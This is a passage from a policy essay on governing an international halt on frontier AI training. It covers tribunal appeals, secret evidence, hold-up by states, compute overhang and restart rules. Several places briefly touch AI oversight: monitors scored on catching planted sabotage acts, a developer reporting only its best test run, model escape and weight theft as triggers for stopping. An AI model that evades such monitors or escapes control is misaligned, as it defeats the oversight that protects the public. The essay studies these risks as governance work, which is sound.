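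An earlier step in the case shows the risk of broad interim orders. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked both sides to avoid anything that might undermine a later order. To be safe, the Authority's lawyers advised the commission to stop considering NORI's application to extend its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. NORI could therefore have lost the contract because of a measure meant to protect it. The commission decided a week later to consider the application after all. A tribunal that pauses an AI inspection might likewise unintentionally pause the review that would let the developer resume training.

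The objection is stronger when a halt depends on secrecy or on cooperation between rivals. If a court in one country suspended the halt for its own developer, other countries might stop complying before the appeal ended. That is a good reason to give one international tribunal the sole power to suspend a halt.

### The American order against Anthropic

The US government's order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how little review a developer can get when nobody has planned a review process. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

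Companies normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that review. Anthropic could probably have appealed to the Commerce Department's under secretary in charge of export controls. But he works for the department that issued the order, his decision is final, and an appeal doesn't suspend an order unless he agrees.

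Anthropic still had two narrow grounds for going to court. It could have argued that officials had plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. In 2022, in a case brought by the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel, a federal appeals court accepted that such a claim is possible despite the exemption, but it set a very demanding standard and the company lost its request for an injunction. Anthropic could also have relied on the Constitution. In 2014 the same court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farms in Oregon. The judges could not review his decision that Ralls's purchase threatened national security, but the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it.

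A ruling like the one for Ralls would have addressed Anthropic's complaint about missing written support, but the company would first have had to show that the order took away a protected property right. The company would then have received an explanation, much as NORI did. A judge probably would not have settled the real disagreement, which was whether the jailbreak was dangerous. The government lifted the order after 18 days, before a court would normally have given a full ruling.

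Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In a statement quoted in RegulatingAI's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company asks for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could provide one by letting a court with technical advisers review orders that block a release. The court would finish its review within a few weeks, and the order would stay in force in the meantime.

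### Secret evidence

Some evidence for a halt has to stay secret. If the board published its test questions, developers could train models to answer them. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and a satellite picture of a hidden data centre might reveal how good the satellite is. But a developer can't rebut evidence it never sees, and officials can use secrecy to hide a weak case.

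The Court of Justice dealt with secret evidence in its last Kadi judgment, in 2013. Judges, not officials, decide whether there are good reasons to withhold evidence from the person concerned. If there are, the court can look for a compromise, such as a summary. If the authorities won't show the evidence even to the judges, the court decides the case on what it has seen. That rule would work well for AI, because it lets governments protect a source but stops them from winning with evidence that no independent person has examined.

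Britain also uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission. In an AI case, the advocate would need an engineer with the same clearance, because a lawyer working alone would probably not notice that a board had counted tokens on the wrong scale.

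### Independence from laboratories and states

The WTO panel in the beef case also erred by consulting two scientists who had taken part in the international food-safety committee that assessed the same hormones, so they were partly judging their own work. The Appellate Body found that this compromised the panel's independence. Canada and the United States objected that such a strict rule would seriously limit the number of recognised experts available (WTO, 2008).

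Both points apply to AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A workable rule would let anyone give evidence in public, where the other side can question them. But people who have recently worked for a frontier developer or held shares in one could not sit on the tribunal or advise it in private, and neither could those who designed or ran the disputed test. Academics and former staff of testing institutes would have to fill most of the places, and the tribunal would need to pay well enough to attract them.

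Governments can undermine a tribunal more easily than companies can. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments until too few members were left. The members of an AI tribunal should therefore stay in office until their successors take over. They should also serve a single long term, so that no government can reward a judge for favorable rulings by reappointing them.

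### Two appeals about Heron

Suppose the review panel has upheld the trigger finding against Heron because the panel missed the error in the token count. The developer has 14 days to appeal to a tribunal of three judges and two technical experts. Training above the limit remains stopped, but the developer can ask permission to continue safety tests on the existing model. The board hands over its sealed records, and the developer's home government may speak at the hearing. The tribunal recounts the tokens on the agreed scale within 45 days and finds the error. No competent board could still find that Heron had crossed the threshold, so the tribunal itself withdraws the finding.

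If the dispute were about something less certain, such as whether the test software suited the threshold, the tribunal would do better to send the case back, explain the fault, and give the board 30 days to decide again. The developer might also want compensation for a mistaken halt. Paying for honest errors could make the board too timid to order halts, so the agreement should limit compensation to cases of bad faith or gross carelessness.

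Now suppose the finding was right, Heron's monitor has caught 97 of 100 planted acts, and the agency has lifted the halt. A neighbouring state hears that the developer ran the test three times and reported only the best result. The state has seven days to appeal. This time a mistaken restart could cause harm before the tribunal rules, so the restart is automatically delayed for 14 days. During that time the tribunal reads the test logs and hears from the developer. If the complaint looks plausible, the tribunal can extend the delay until it rules, again within 45 days.

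The judges have to decide only whether the developer broke the limit on retests, not whether the monitor is safe. If it did, they overturn the decision to lift the halt, and the halt continues while independent testers start again with new questions. If it didn't, training resumes and no other state may bring the same complaint.

The agreement should allow only one automatic delay for each decision to lift a halt, and any other state that objects should have to join the first appeal. Otherwise, 40 members could appeal one after another and delay a restart for 560 days without winning any of the appeals.

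## Keeping a halt in place to win other demands

An appeal helps a developer when the technical agency has made a mistake, but much less when a government votes against lifting a halt because it wants something else. Such a government might accept that Heron's monitor works and still withhold its vote until it gets advanced chips, a trade deal or relief from unrelated sanctions.

### Hold-up and issue linkage

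Economists call this problem *hold-up*. It arises when one party has to spend money first and then needs another party's consent to benefit from the spending. Suppose a restart is worth 100 to Heron's home country, and building the safeguards required for release costs 30. Before spending anything, the country stands to gain 70. Once it has spent the 30, it can't get that money back, so it would pay up to 100 for the missing vote. If it expects a demand above 70, it won't build the safeguards.

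The government making the demand then loses too, because it has no restart to offer in exchange for concessions. It would do better to promise in advance to ask for only a modest concession, but it could still ask for more later.

Making agreement on one subject depend on another is called *issue linkage*. It can stop a country from complying even before anyone names a price, if the country doubts that it will get what it was promised. Let *q* now stand for the chance that compliance brings relief, *V* for the value of relief and *C* for the cost of complying. The country complies only if

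$$qV > C$$

If *V* is 100 and *C* is 30, compliance stops when the chance falls below 30%. The chance falls quickly as more governments must consent. If each of twelve members is 90% likely to judge a restart on the safety evidence alone, and they decide independently, the chance that all twelve do so is only 28%.

### Iraq after 1991

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the UN set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme, and accept inspections. Under paragraph 22 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. Because the Council had to agree,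 the United States could use the reverse veto to keep the ban in force.

American officials wanted more than disarmament before sanctions on Iraq ended. Albright (1997), then secretary of state, rejected the view in *Policy Speech on Iraq* that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She insisted that Iraq prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every relevant Council resolution, and said there was overwhelming evidence that Saddam Hussein's intentions "will never be peaceful". The Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* quoted paragraph 22 against her the next day. In 1998 her spokesman told reporters that lifting sanctions was "a long way off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*.

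Iraq had the better reading of paragraph 22, which mentions neither Kuwaiti prisoners nor Saddam's intentions. Albright had more support in paragraph 21, which let the Council consider Iraq's policies in general when it reviewed the separate ban on selling goods to Iraq. Each government could cite the test it preferred because the resolution contained both a narrow one and a broad one.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter in a 2025 book on coercion, uses a 2004 CIA review and recordings of Saddam's meetings, which coalition forces captured in 2003, to show how his government saw its chances of getting sanctions lifted. As early as August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up his weapons and got "not even a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that this would end the sanctions immediately. It didn't, and in 1994 Saddam moved troops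 towards Kuwait to try to force an end to them.

Saddam later told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". The CIA review concluded that Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998 partly because it believed the UN would never certify that it had complied. Rolf Ekéus, who had led the inspections, said afterwards that his strategy could work only if sanctions could credibly end, which was politically untenable for American leaders.

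By then *q* was probably too low for compliance to seem worthwhile. But a low *q* can't explain why Iraqi officials concealed past weapons work in 1991, when, by the chapter's own assessment, the promise of relief was still highly credible. Albright blamed the length of the sanctions on Iraqi lies. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a trap in which both new admissions and continued denial made relief unlikely, and adds that Iraq's leaders struggled to control their subordinates. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq released a large collection of hidden documents. The CIA later judged the release a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time it deepened suspicion.

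Another explanation is that the inspectors demanded too much of Saddam by seeking access to his palaces and security services. The chapter accepts that the size of the demands mattered, especially after 1998. It also concedes that its theory doesn't explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had little reason to expect relief. Perhaps he had less to lose by complying then, since Iraq had no such weapons left to give up and faced an invasion. The American position doesn't explain Iraq's early deceit, but it probably removed much of the reason to stop.

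### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

The United States kept a trade restriction on Russia for 18 years after finding that Russia had met the condition for lifting it. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974, denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly to help Soviet Jews leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013) records that Russia received normal rates from June 1992 and was found in full compliance in September 1994. Lifting the amendment for a country took an act of Congress, and Congress released Ukraine in 2006 but kept Russia under it.

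Keeping the Jackson-Vanik amendment in force against Russia did much less harm than the sanctions on Iraq, because Russia already had the lower tariffs and lacked only a guarantee that they would last. It also did very little harm to the United States until Russia joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012. Members must give each other normal trade terms without conditions, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Russia and Moldova Jackson-Vanik Repeal and Magnitsky Rule of Law Accountability Act* (2012) explains that Russia would not have to give American companies the full benefit of its new commitments while the amendment applied.

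The White House wanted a simple trade bill, but Senator John McCain insisted that repeal "must be accompanied by" the Magnitsky Act, according to The Moscow Times (2012). That act imposed sanctions on people linked to the imprisonment and death of the Russian lawyer Sergei Magnitsky. Congress passed both measures in one law in December 2012. The Finance Committee rejected a further demand, voting 16 to 8 against delaying Russia's new trade status until Russia stopped sending arms to Syria.

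Congress repealed the Jackson-Vanik amendment without first requiring Russia to do anything about the Magnitsky case. It replaced a restriction on a whole country's trade with sanctions on individuals, which probably made repeal easier for sceptical lawmakers to support. The Russian government was still angry, and *Jackson-Vanik amendment repealed; Magnitsky provisions draw Russian ire* (Crook, 2013) reports that agreements on adoption and fighting crime ended.

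### Russia's demand in March 2022

On 5 March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia demanded a written guarantee that the new Western sanctions would not harm its trade, investment or military cooperation with Iran. Negotiators had spent 11 months trying to revive the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and were close to agreement, so Russia made its demand when the other parties had the most to lose.

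According to a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace, the American secretary of state called the demand "irrelevant", and a French official called it "blackmail". Britain, France and Germany urged Russia not to add "extraneous conditions". On 11 March the European Union's coordinator paused the talks, although the final text was "essentially ready".

Four days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that he had received written guarantees on nuclear cooperation with Iran. Given that scope, Axios' *Lavrov says Russia received "written guarantees" over Iran deal* (2022) suggested that he might be retreating from his wider demand. IranWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Russia had settled for protection of its assigned work under the 2015 deal, such as a uranium swap with Iran.

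The demand interrupted the talks, but it probably wasn't the only reason they failed. Iranian officials blamed the delay on American reluctance to lift sanctions, and the Iran specialist Ray Takeyh wrote at the time that the cause was not entirely clear. Russia appears to have narrowed its demand within days, yet the parties never revived the deal.

### Who could do this in an AI halt

A rival state is the most obvious party to keep a halt in place to win other demands. Under the MIRI draft treaty, either China or the United States could block the end of a halt. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) lists disputes over chip smuggling, remote access to American chips, and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to copy a larger one. China could refuse to lift a halt until the United States relaxed its chip controls, and the United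 States could refuse until the unauthorised distillation stopped. Both demands concern AI, so either government could present its own as a matter of safety.

In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on remote access to chips hours before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left for talks in China that covered AI risk. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) describes the new rule as a signal of resolve, which is different from an offer to withdraw it in exchange for cooperation on safety.

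The home state of a leading developer could benefit from delaying the end of a halt. If the halt leaves its companies with the best models on the market, each extra month protects their sales while other countries become more willing to make concessions. A government could also use a domestic halt to pressure its own developer, for example to get better terms on a military contract.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, so some might suspect that the government kept the Fable 5 order in place to win other demands. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) mentions the dispute as background, not as a condition for lifting the order. According to its sources, officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had addressed the government's security concerns.

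A state without frontier laboratories may lose little while training is stopped, so it can hold out for money, computing power or access to the best models. Its demand may be fair, since it shares the danger and might get few of the benefits. How much it could obtain depends on the voting rule. If a restart needs 30 of the 40 members' votes and 29 already support it, the supporters need to satisfy only one of the 11 who want money, and competition among those 11 should lower the price. The 11 could raise it by agreeing to bargain as a bloc. Under a consensus rule, the supporters would have to satisfy all 11.

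### The case for linkage

Linking issues can also make agreement possible. Suppose lifting a halt would benefit one country by 50 points and harm its rival by 20, because the rival fears falling further behind. The rival would vote against lifting the halt on its own. But if the first country also relaxed an export rule, losing 10 points while its rival gained 30, the first country would come out 40 ahead and the rival 10 ahead.

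The Iran deal exchanged sanctions relief for nuclear limits. The Heritage Foundation's *After WTO Membership* describes Jackson–Vanik as an important tool for promoting human rights during the Cold War and supports the Magnitsky Act as a way to continue that commitment.

A useful bargain often differs from hold-up mainly in its timing. Iran knew what it would receive before it dismantled equipment, whereas Russia made its 2022 demand when the text was almost finished. Governments that want chips, money or access from an AI agreement should ask before the halt begins, when the other countries can still refuse to join.

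Even an early bargain can be dangerous if it changes votes on safety. Suppose the rival in the example opposes a restart because it thinks the monitor is unreliable. The export concession might persuade it to vote for the restart anyway, despite a danger to all 40 members, most of whom get nothing from the exchange. Governments should therefore be free to bargain over the burdens and benefits of a halt, but not over the technical agency's findings.

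### Reducing the power to hold out

Drafters could limit hold-up with a closed list of release conditions, automatic lifting once the agency certifies that they have been met, or a halt that lapses by default. The last of these may end a halt even if nobody complies, so the compliance condition needs one more term. If *q*₀ is the chance of relief without compliance, a country complies only when

$$(q - q_0)V > C$$

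The table keeps *V* at 100 and *C* at 30. The percentages are assumptions chosen to show how the rules differ.

| Rule | Chance of relief with compliance | Chance without it | Gain from complying, before cost | Does the country comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with no fixed conditions | 20% | 0% | 20 | No |
| Closed list, followed by a vote | 50% | 0% | 50 | Yes |
| Automatic lifting on certification | 90% | 5% | 85 | Yes |
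| Lapse unless members renew | 95% | 70% | 25 | No |

**A closed list** of conditions for a restart makes an unrelated demand easier to spot, because a government that wants to block the restart has to claim that a listed condition is unmet, and others can check that claim. Paragraph 22 was close to a closed list, but it didn't help Iraq much because the Council still had to agree that the conditions were met. A government that wants chips can also hide that demand by expressing doubts about the monitor.

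**Lifting on certification** means the halt ends when an agency certifies that its conditions have been met, without a final vote. UN sanctions on Iran were lifted this way in 2016, after the nuclear inspectors' report. The certificate must have legal force. American presidents certified Russia's compliance with the Jackson-Vanik amendment for 18 years, but that did not remove the amendment. The agency also needs permission to overlook gaps that don't affect safety. In 1998 Saddam Hussein complained that Iraq had met 95% of the UN's demands and might spend another ten years on the rest. He had an interest in saying so, but any inspectorate could find the last gaps impossible to close when old records no longer exist.

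Under **lapse by default**, members can no longer prolong a halt by refusing to vote, but a country can simply wait, as in the last row of the table. Members can also use the threat of ending a halt as leverage. If renewal takes 30 of the 40 votes, any 11 members can block it, so they can demand concessions for keeping a halt that everyone knows is still necessary.

Certification against a closed list is the best of the three options for conditions that inspectors can count. Where governments must still vote on whether it is safe to resume training, members who vote no should have to name the unmet condition in writing. A tribunal could then set aside a refusal that openly depends on an unrelated demand, though it could rarely prove a hidden motive.

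Countries without frontier laboratories could receive money and access through a separate fund, agreed before the halt begins. Payments should continue on the same terms whether training is stopped or running, so that no member can increase its share by delaying a restart.

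## What happens when training restarts

However a halt ends, developers may by then have much more computing power and better methods than when they stopped. A decision to resume could lead to a series of small, tested steps or to one enormous training run.

### How much computing power a halt stores up

Suppose a halt on frontier training lasts two years. The largest clusters keep growing 2.5 times a year, because companies still need chips to run existing models. Researchers also keep finding better methods, so that a given amount of calculation achieves three times as much each year, which matches the rate of improvement cited in the MIRI paper. *Effective compute* is the amount of calculation adjusted for better methods. If clusters grow by a factor *g* a year and methods improve by a factor *m*, then after *T* years the largest possible run has grown by

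$$(g \times m)^T = (2.5 \times 3)^2 \approx 56$$

The first training run after the halt could therefore use about 56 times the effective compute of the last run before the halt. The extra compute that builds up during a halt is often called overhang.

Without a halt, developers might have reached the same point in the same two years through several models. With a new model every six months, each would have used about 2.7 times the effective compute of the one before, and people could have found its faults before the next arrived. A halt followed by one huge run skips those intermediate models.

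The result depends heavily on what else stops.

| During the two years | Growth of largest cluster | Gain from methods | First run compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters grow and research continues | 6.25 | 9 | 56 times |
| Clusters grow, but methods improve only threefold in total | 6.25 | 3 | 19 times |
| Clusters stay the same size and research continues | 1 | 9 | 9 times |
| Clusters grow and research stops | 6.25 | 1 | 6 times |
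| Scrapping old chips shrinks the largest cluster to a tenth | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 times |

Stopping chip production might not by itself achieve what the third row describes, because a company could combine existing chips into a larger cluster. The hardwired pause could achieve something like what the last row describes, because it would phase out the chips that can train frontier models.

The figure of 56 also assumes that a developer uses its whole cluster for one run, for as long as the last run took, and that methods tested on small models work at a much larger scale. The assumption about scale is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

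Banning large training runs doesn't necessarily slow research into methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which methods improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. In this model, a halt would slow progress on methods if it limited experiments, but could speed it up if it freed training chips for them. The model leaves out research labour, so it would stop being accurate if AI systems could improve methods without more chips.

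A narrow halt may gain very little time. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. They think their model slightly understates the delay.

### Does a halt only postpone the jump?

Critics of a pause argue that progress would arrive later and all at once. The blogger Scott Alexander describes this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Hardware would keep improving during a six-month pause, so AI would make "one giant jump" when the pause ended. At the growth rates above, six months of growth would amount to a factor of only 2.7, about an ordinary step between models. The objection is much stronger against a halt of several years.

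The economist Li Gan models a three-year pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the leading country pauses at the start of that period and its compute doubles every six months during the pause, it makes the same progress in under four months after restarting.

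One reply is that such jumps are rare in history. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger (2023) looked for them in other technologies and found no clear case. A reader suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, after which the United States built warships very quickly. Heninger found that the American fleet did seem to fit the pattern, but he distrusted the data and thought that navies grow mainly in response to the international situation. Another reader pointed out that the United States was at war at the time.

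This is weak evidence about AI, because few technologies have an input that keeps getting cheaper during a pause. A commenter on AI Impacts' site makes this point, arguing that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mostly on compute.

AI Impacts doubts that developers would fully catch up to where they would have been without a halt. Selling better models brings in money and talent, and the models speed up research, so a halt interrupts some of what drives progress. A commenter on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* also suggests that progress might return only gradually and partly to its old path. Even a partial jump in capabilities could be dangerous, though. AI Impacts considers time most valuable when models are close to being very dangerous, and a sudden jump would leave developers little time at that stage.

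Developers also don't have to use the compute they accumulated during a halt for a sudden jump in capabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that if compute doubles every six months, a laboratory that normally gives half its compute to capability research could restart a year late and proceed at its original pace with one eighth. It could use the freed compute for safety research. If clusters grew 2.5 times a year, the share needed after two years would be 8%. A competitive company is unlikely to leave the freed 42% to safety unless a rule requires it.

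Gan also questions whether moving quickly is always worse. In Gan's model, some danger comes from each month spent with a powerful AI system, and some from each step to a stronger one. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because developers later spend less time at the dangerous levels. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. The benefit depends on the assumption that taking the same steps faster doesn't make each one more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if it does, as critics of a pause fear.

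Safety research matters much more in these calculations. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If both pause for two years while safety research continues, it falls to 7%, assuming the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level. If the second country's development remains dangerous after that, the probability with the pause is 79%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, but they suggest that an agreement that ends on the day training restarts could waste most of what the halt achieved.

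Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that restraint could do harm if stored-up progress reaches a society that hasn't adapted, though he still supports being ready to restrain AI. The AI Futures Project also takes this objection seriously. It proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute because of the risk of a very fast takeoff after an agreement collapses. The objection is a good reason not to end a long halt abruptly, but it doesn't rule out a halt that ends gradually and lets safety research continue in the meantime.

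### Four ways to restart

Letting everyone resume training at the same time is the simplest arrangement and needs no new institution. But it puts no limit on the first run, so the safeguards that justified the restart would immediately be applied to a model far more capable than the ones they were tested on.

With **rising ceilings**, developers may train up to a limit, stop for tests, and go further only if the results are good. AI Impacts suggests a gradually increasing ceiling as one way to avoid a jump. The first ceiling should be lower if methods have improved. After a ninefold improvement, for example, it should be about one ninth of the old limit on operations. That would produce a model roughly as capable as the last, and evaluators could check whether the new methods had changed its behaviour before anyone trained a stronger one.

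Each later ceiling might allow three times the effective compute of the one before. Training would take up little of each step, so testing would determine how quickly the ceiling rises. William Fithian estimated in Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months. With 56 times the effective compute, a developer could repeat a five-month run in about three days and complete one three times as large in about eight.

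Four steps would cover the factor of 56 if nothing else changed, but larger clusters and better methods would still multiply capacity by 7.5 each year. If each step took four months, the ceiling would catch up with capacity after about three years. At six months a step it would take about 22 years, and at seven it would never catch up. Evaluators may well need that long for each step, but the unused capacity would remain available to anyone who broke the agreement. Also limiting cluster growth would reduce this danger.

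Governments could also limit how developers divide their compute. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies, after a temporary pause, to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, with these shares adjusted as measured capabilities change. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. If a laboratory had used half its compute for capability research before the two-year halt, 5% of its compute afterward would equal about five eighths of that amount, because its clusters would have grown. The group warns that constant shares would slow progress mostly at low capability levels, where extra time is least useful, so the limits should tighten as models get stronger.

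**Licences for single runs** would let a regulator set different conditions for each run, such as its size, its training environments and the points at which it must stop. They suit unusual projects, but they give officials a lot of discretion. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit applies equally to every company, whereas a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased. A regulator would also have to count linked runs together, or a developer could split one large run into several small ones.

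Governments could instead let **one supervised project** go first. Inspectors could concentrate on a single site, and only one group would train a model whose abilities nobody had seen. But Carlsmith worries that international restraint tends to concentrate power and centralise development, and a single project would do both. Researchers writing in Mint already fear that a pause could turn frontier developers into privileged monopolists, and choosing one of them to run the project would make this worse.

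A combination would probably work best, with a jointly supervised project making the first run at each new ceiling. If the model passed, all developers could train up to that ceiling. Licences would cover only the exceptions. The supervised project would still be ahead for a few months at a time, so it should work under the same terms as a research exemption, and its operators should not use the model for their own research during those months.

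### Starting at the same time

If a training run that triples effective compute takes eight days, a developer that learns of the restart a week early gains nearly enough time for one tripling. Even without training during that week, it could reassign chips that were serving customers and prepare its data. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data during a pause for later use, and those that expected an early restart would have more reason to do so.

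An agreement could therefore set these rules:

1. The deciding body tells every member and publishes its decision at the same moment.
2. Training begins at a fixed hour 30 days later, and inspectors check the large clusters until then.
3. Officials who know the decision in advance may not discuss it with developers.
4. Each new ceiling opens for all developers on one date, even if some reached the previous one sooner.

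A common start still favors developers with more chips. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, and a developer with half as many chips would need twice as long for the same run. Shared ceilings limit this lead because the faster developer has to wait at the next one. The slower country might ask for a later start to build more clusters, but granting such requests would bring back the hold-up problem.

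Trust could also fail just before the restart. Carlsmith gives the example of a country that puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. That country has good reason to do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or rushing. A false rumour that the rival had started early could therefore lead it to start early itself. Inspectors should be able to answer such rumours within hours, using live records from the main clusters.

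A secret early start becomes more tempting the longer a halt lasts. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the beginning of a pause, but less than six months after two years, because its compute has grown. Inspectors who took ten months to detect the training could still warn the leader in time at the beginning, but not at the end, so inspections should become more frequent as the restart approaches. But catching up may not be enough to win the race. In the scenario, even a follower that trains secretly throughout a three-year pause doesn't reach the final level first, because the leader advances so quickly once it restarts. An early start is most dangerous if the cheating country can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

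### Stopping again

The restart decision should list what would stop training again. Suitable triggers include an escape, a monitor that misses more sabotage than the agreement allows, a model much stronger than developers predicted for its ceiling, and inspectors losing access. The technical agency should pause the affected run within an hour, before any snapback vote. The Iran deal's snapback procedure allows 65 days, in which a developer could complete eight runs of the size described above.

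Members wouldn't always need to return to a complete halt. If a model failed at the third ceiling, they could lower the limit to the second, where safeguards had already passed. Governments would probably agree to this more readily than to a complete halt, and researchers could keep working on the fault. If the failure also cast doubt on the earlier tests, the limit would have to fall further. Meanwhile, chips and methods would keep improving, so the next restart would begin with more unused compute.

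A vote can't undo a finished training run, because the model's weights are a file that a company can copy. Inspectors can watch a developer delete the copies they know about, but they can't prove that no others exist. Deletion also wouldn't remove what researchers learned from the run or what smaller models learned from the model's answers, and it could destroy useful evidence about the failure. A better rule would place the weights in a sealed facility that opens only with the consent of the agency and at least two governments, so that researchers could still study the model in isolation.

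Governments can restrict the use of a finished model much faster than they can agree on what to do with it. After the American order of June 2026, Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Wesley Holliday suggested in Nautilus that manufacturers could design inference-only chips to run only approved models, which would let governments keep a dangerous model off most new hardware.

Such restrictions fail if a copy of the model has already leaked onto ordinary chips. A reader of AI Impacts' post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. Newer models may need more, but a group might still be able to run a stolen model in secret even if it could never hide a frontier training run. Developers should therefore be required to have protections for the weights in place before each run begins. Governments should also ban publishing the weights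 of any model above the old limit for as long as they might need to withdraw it.
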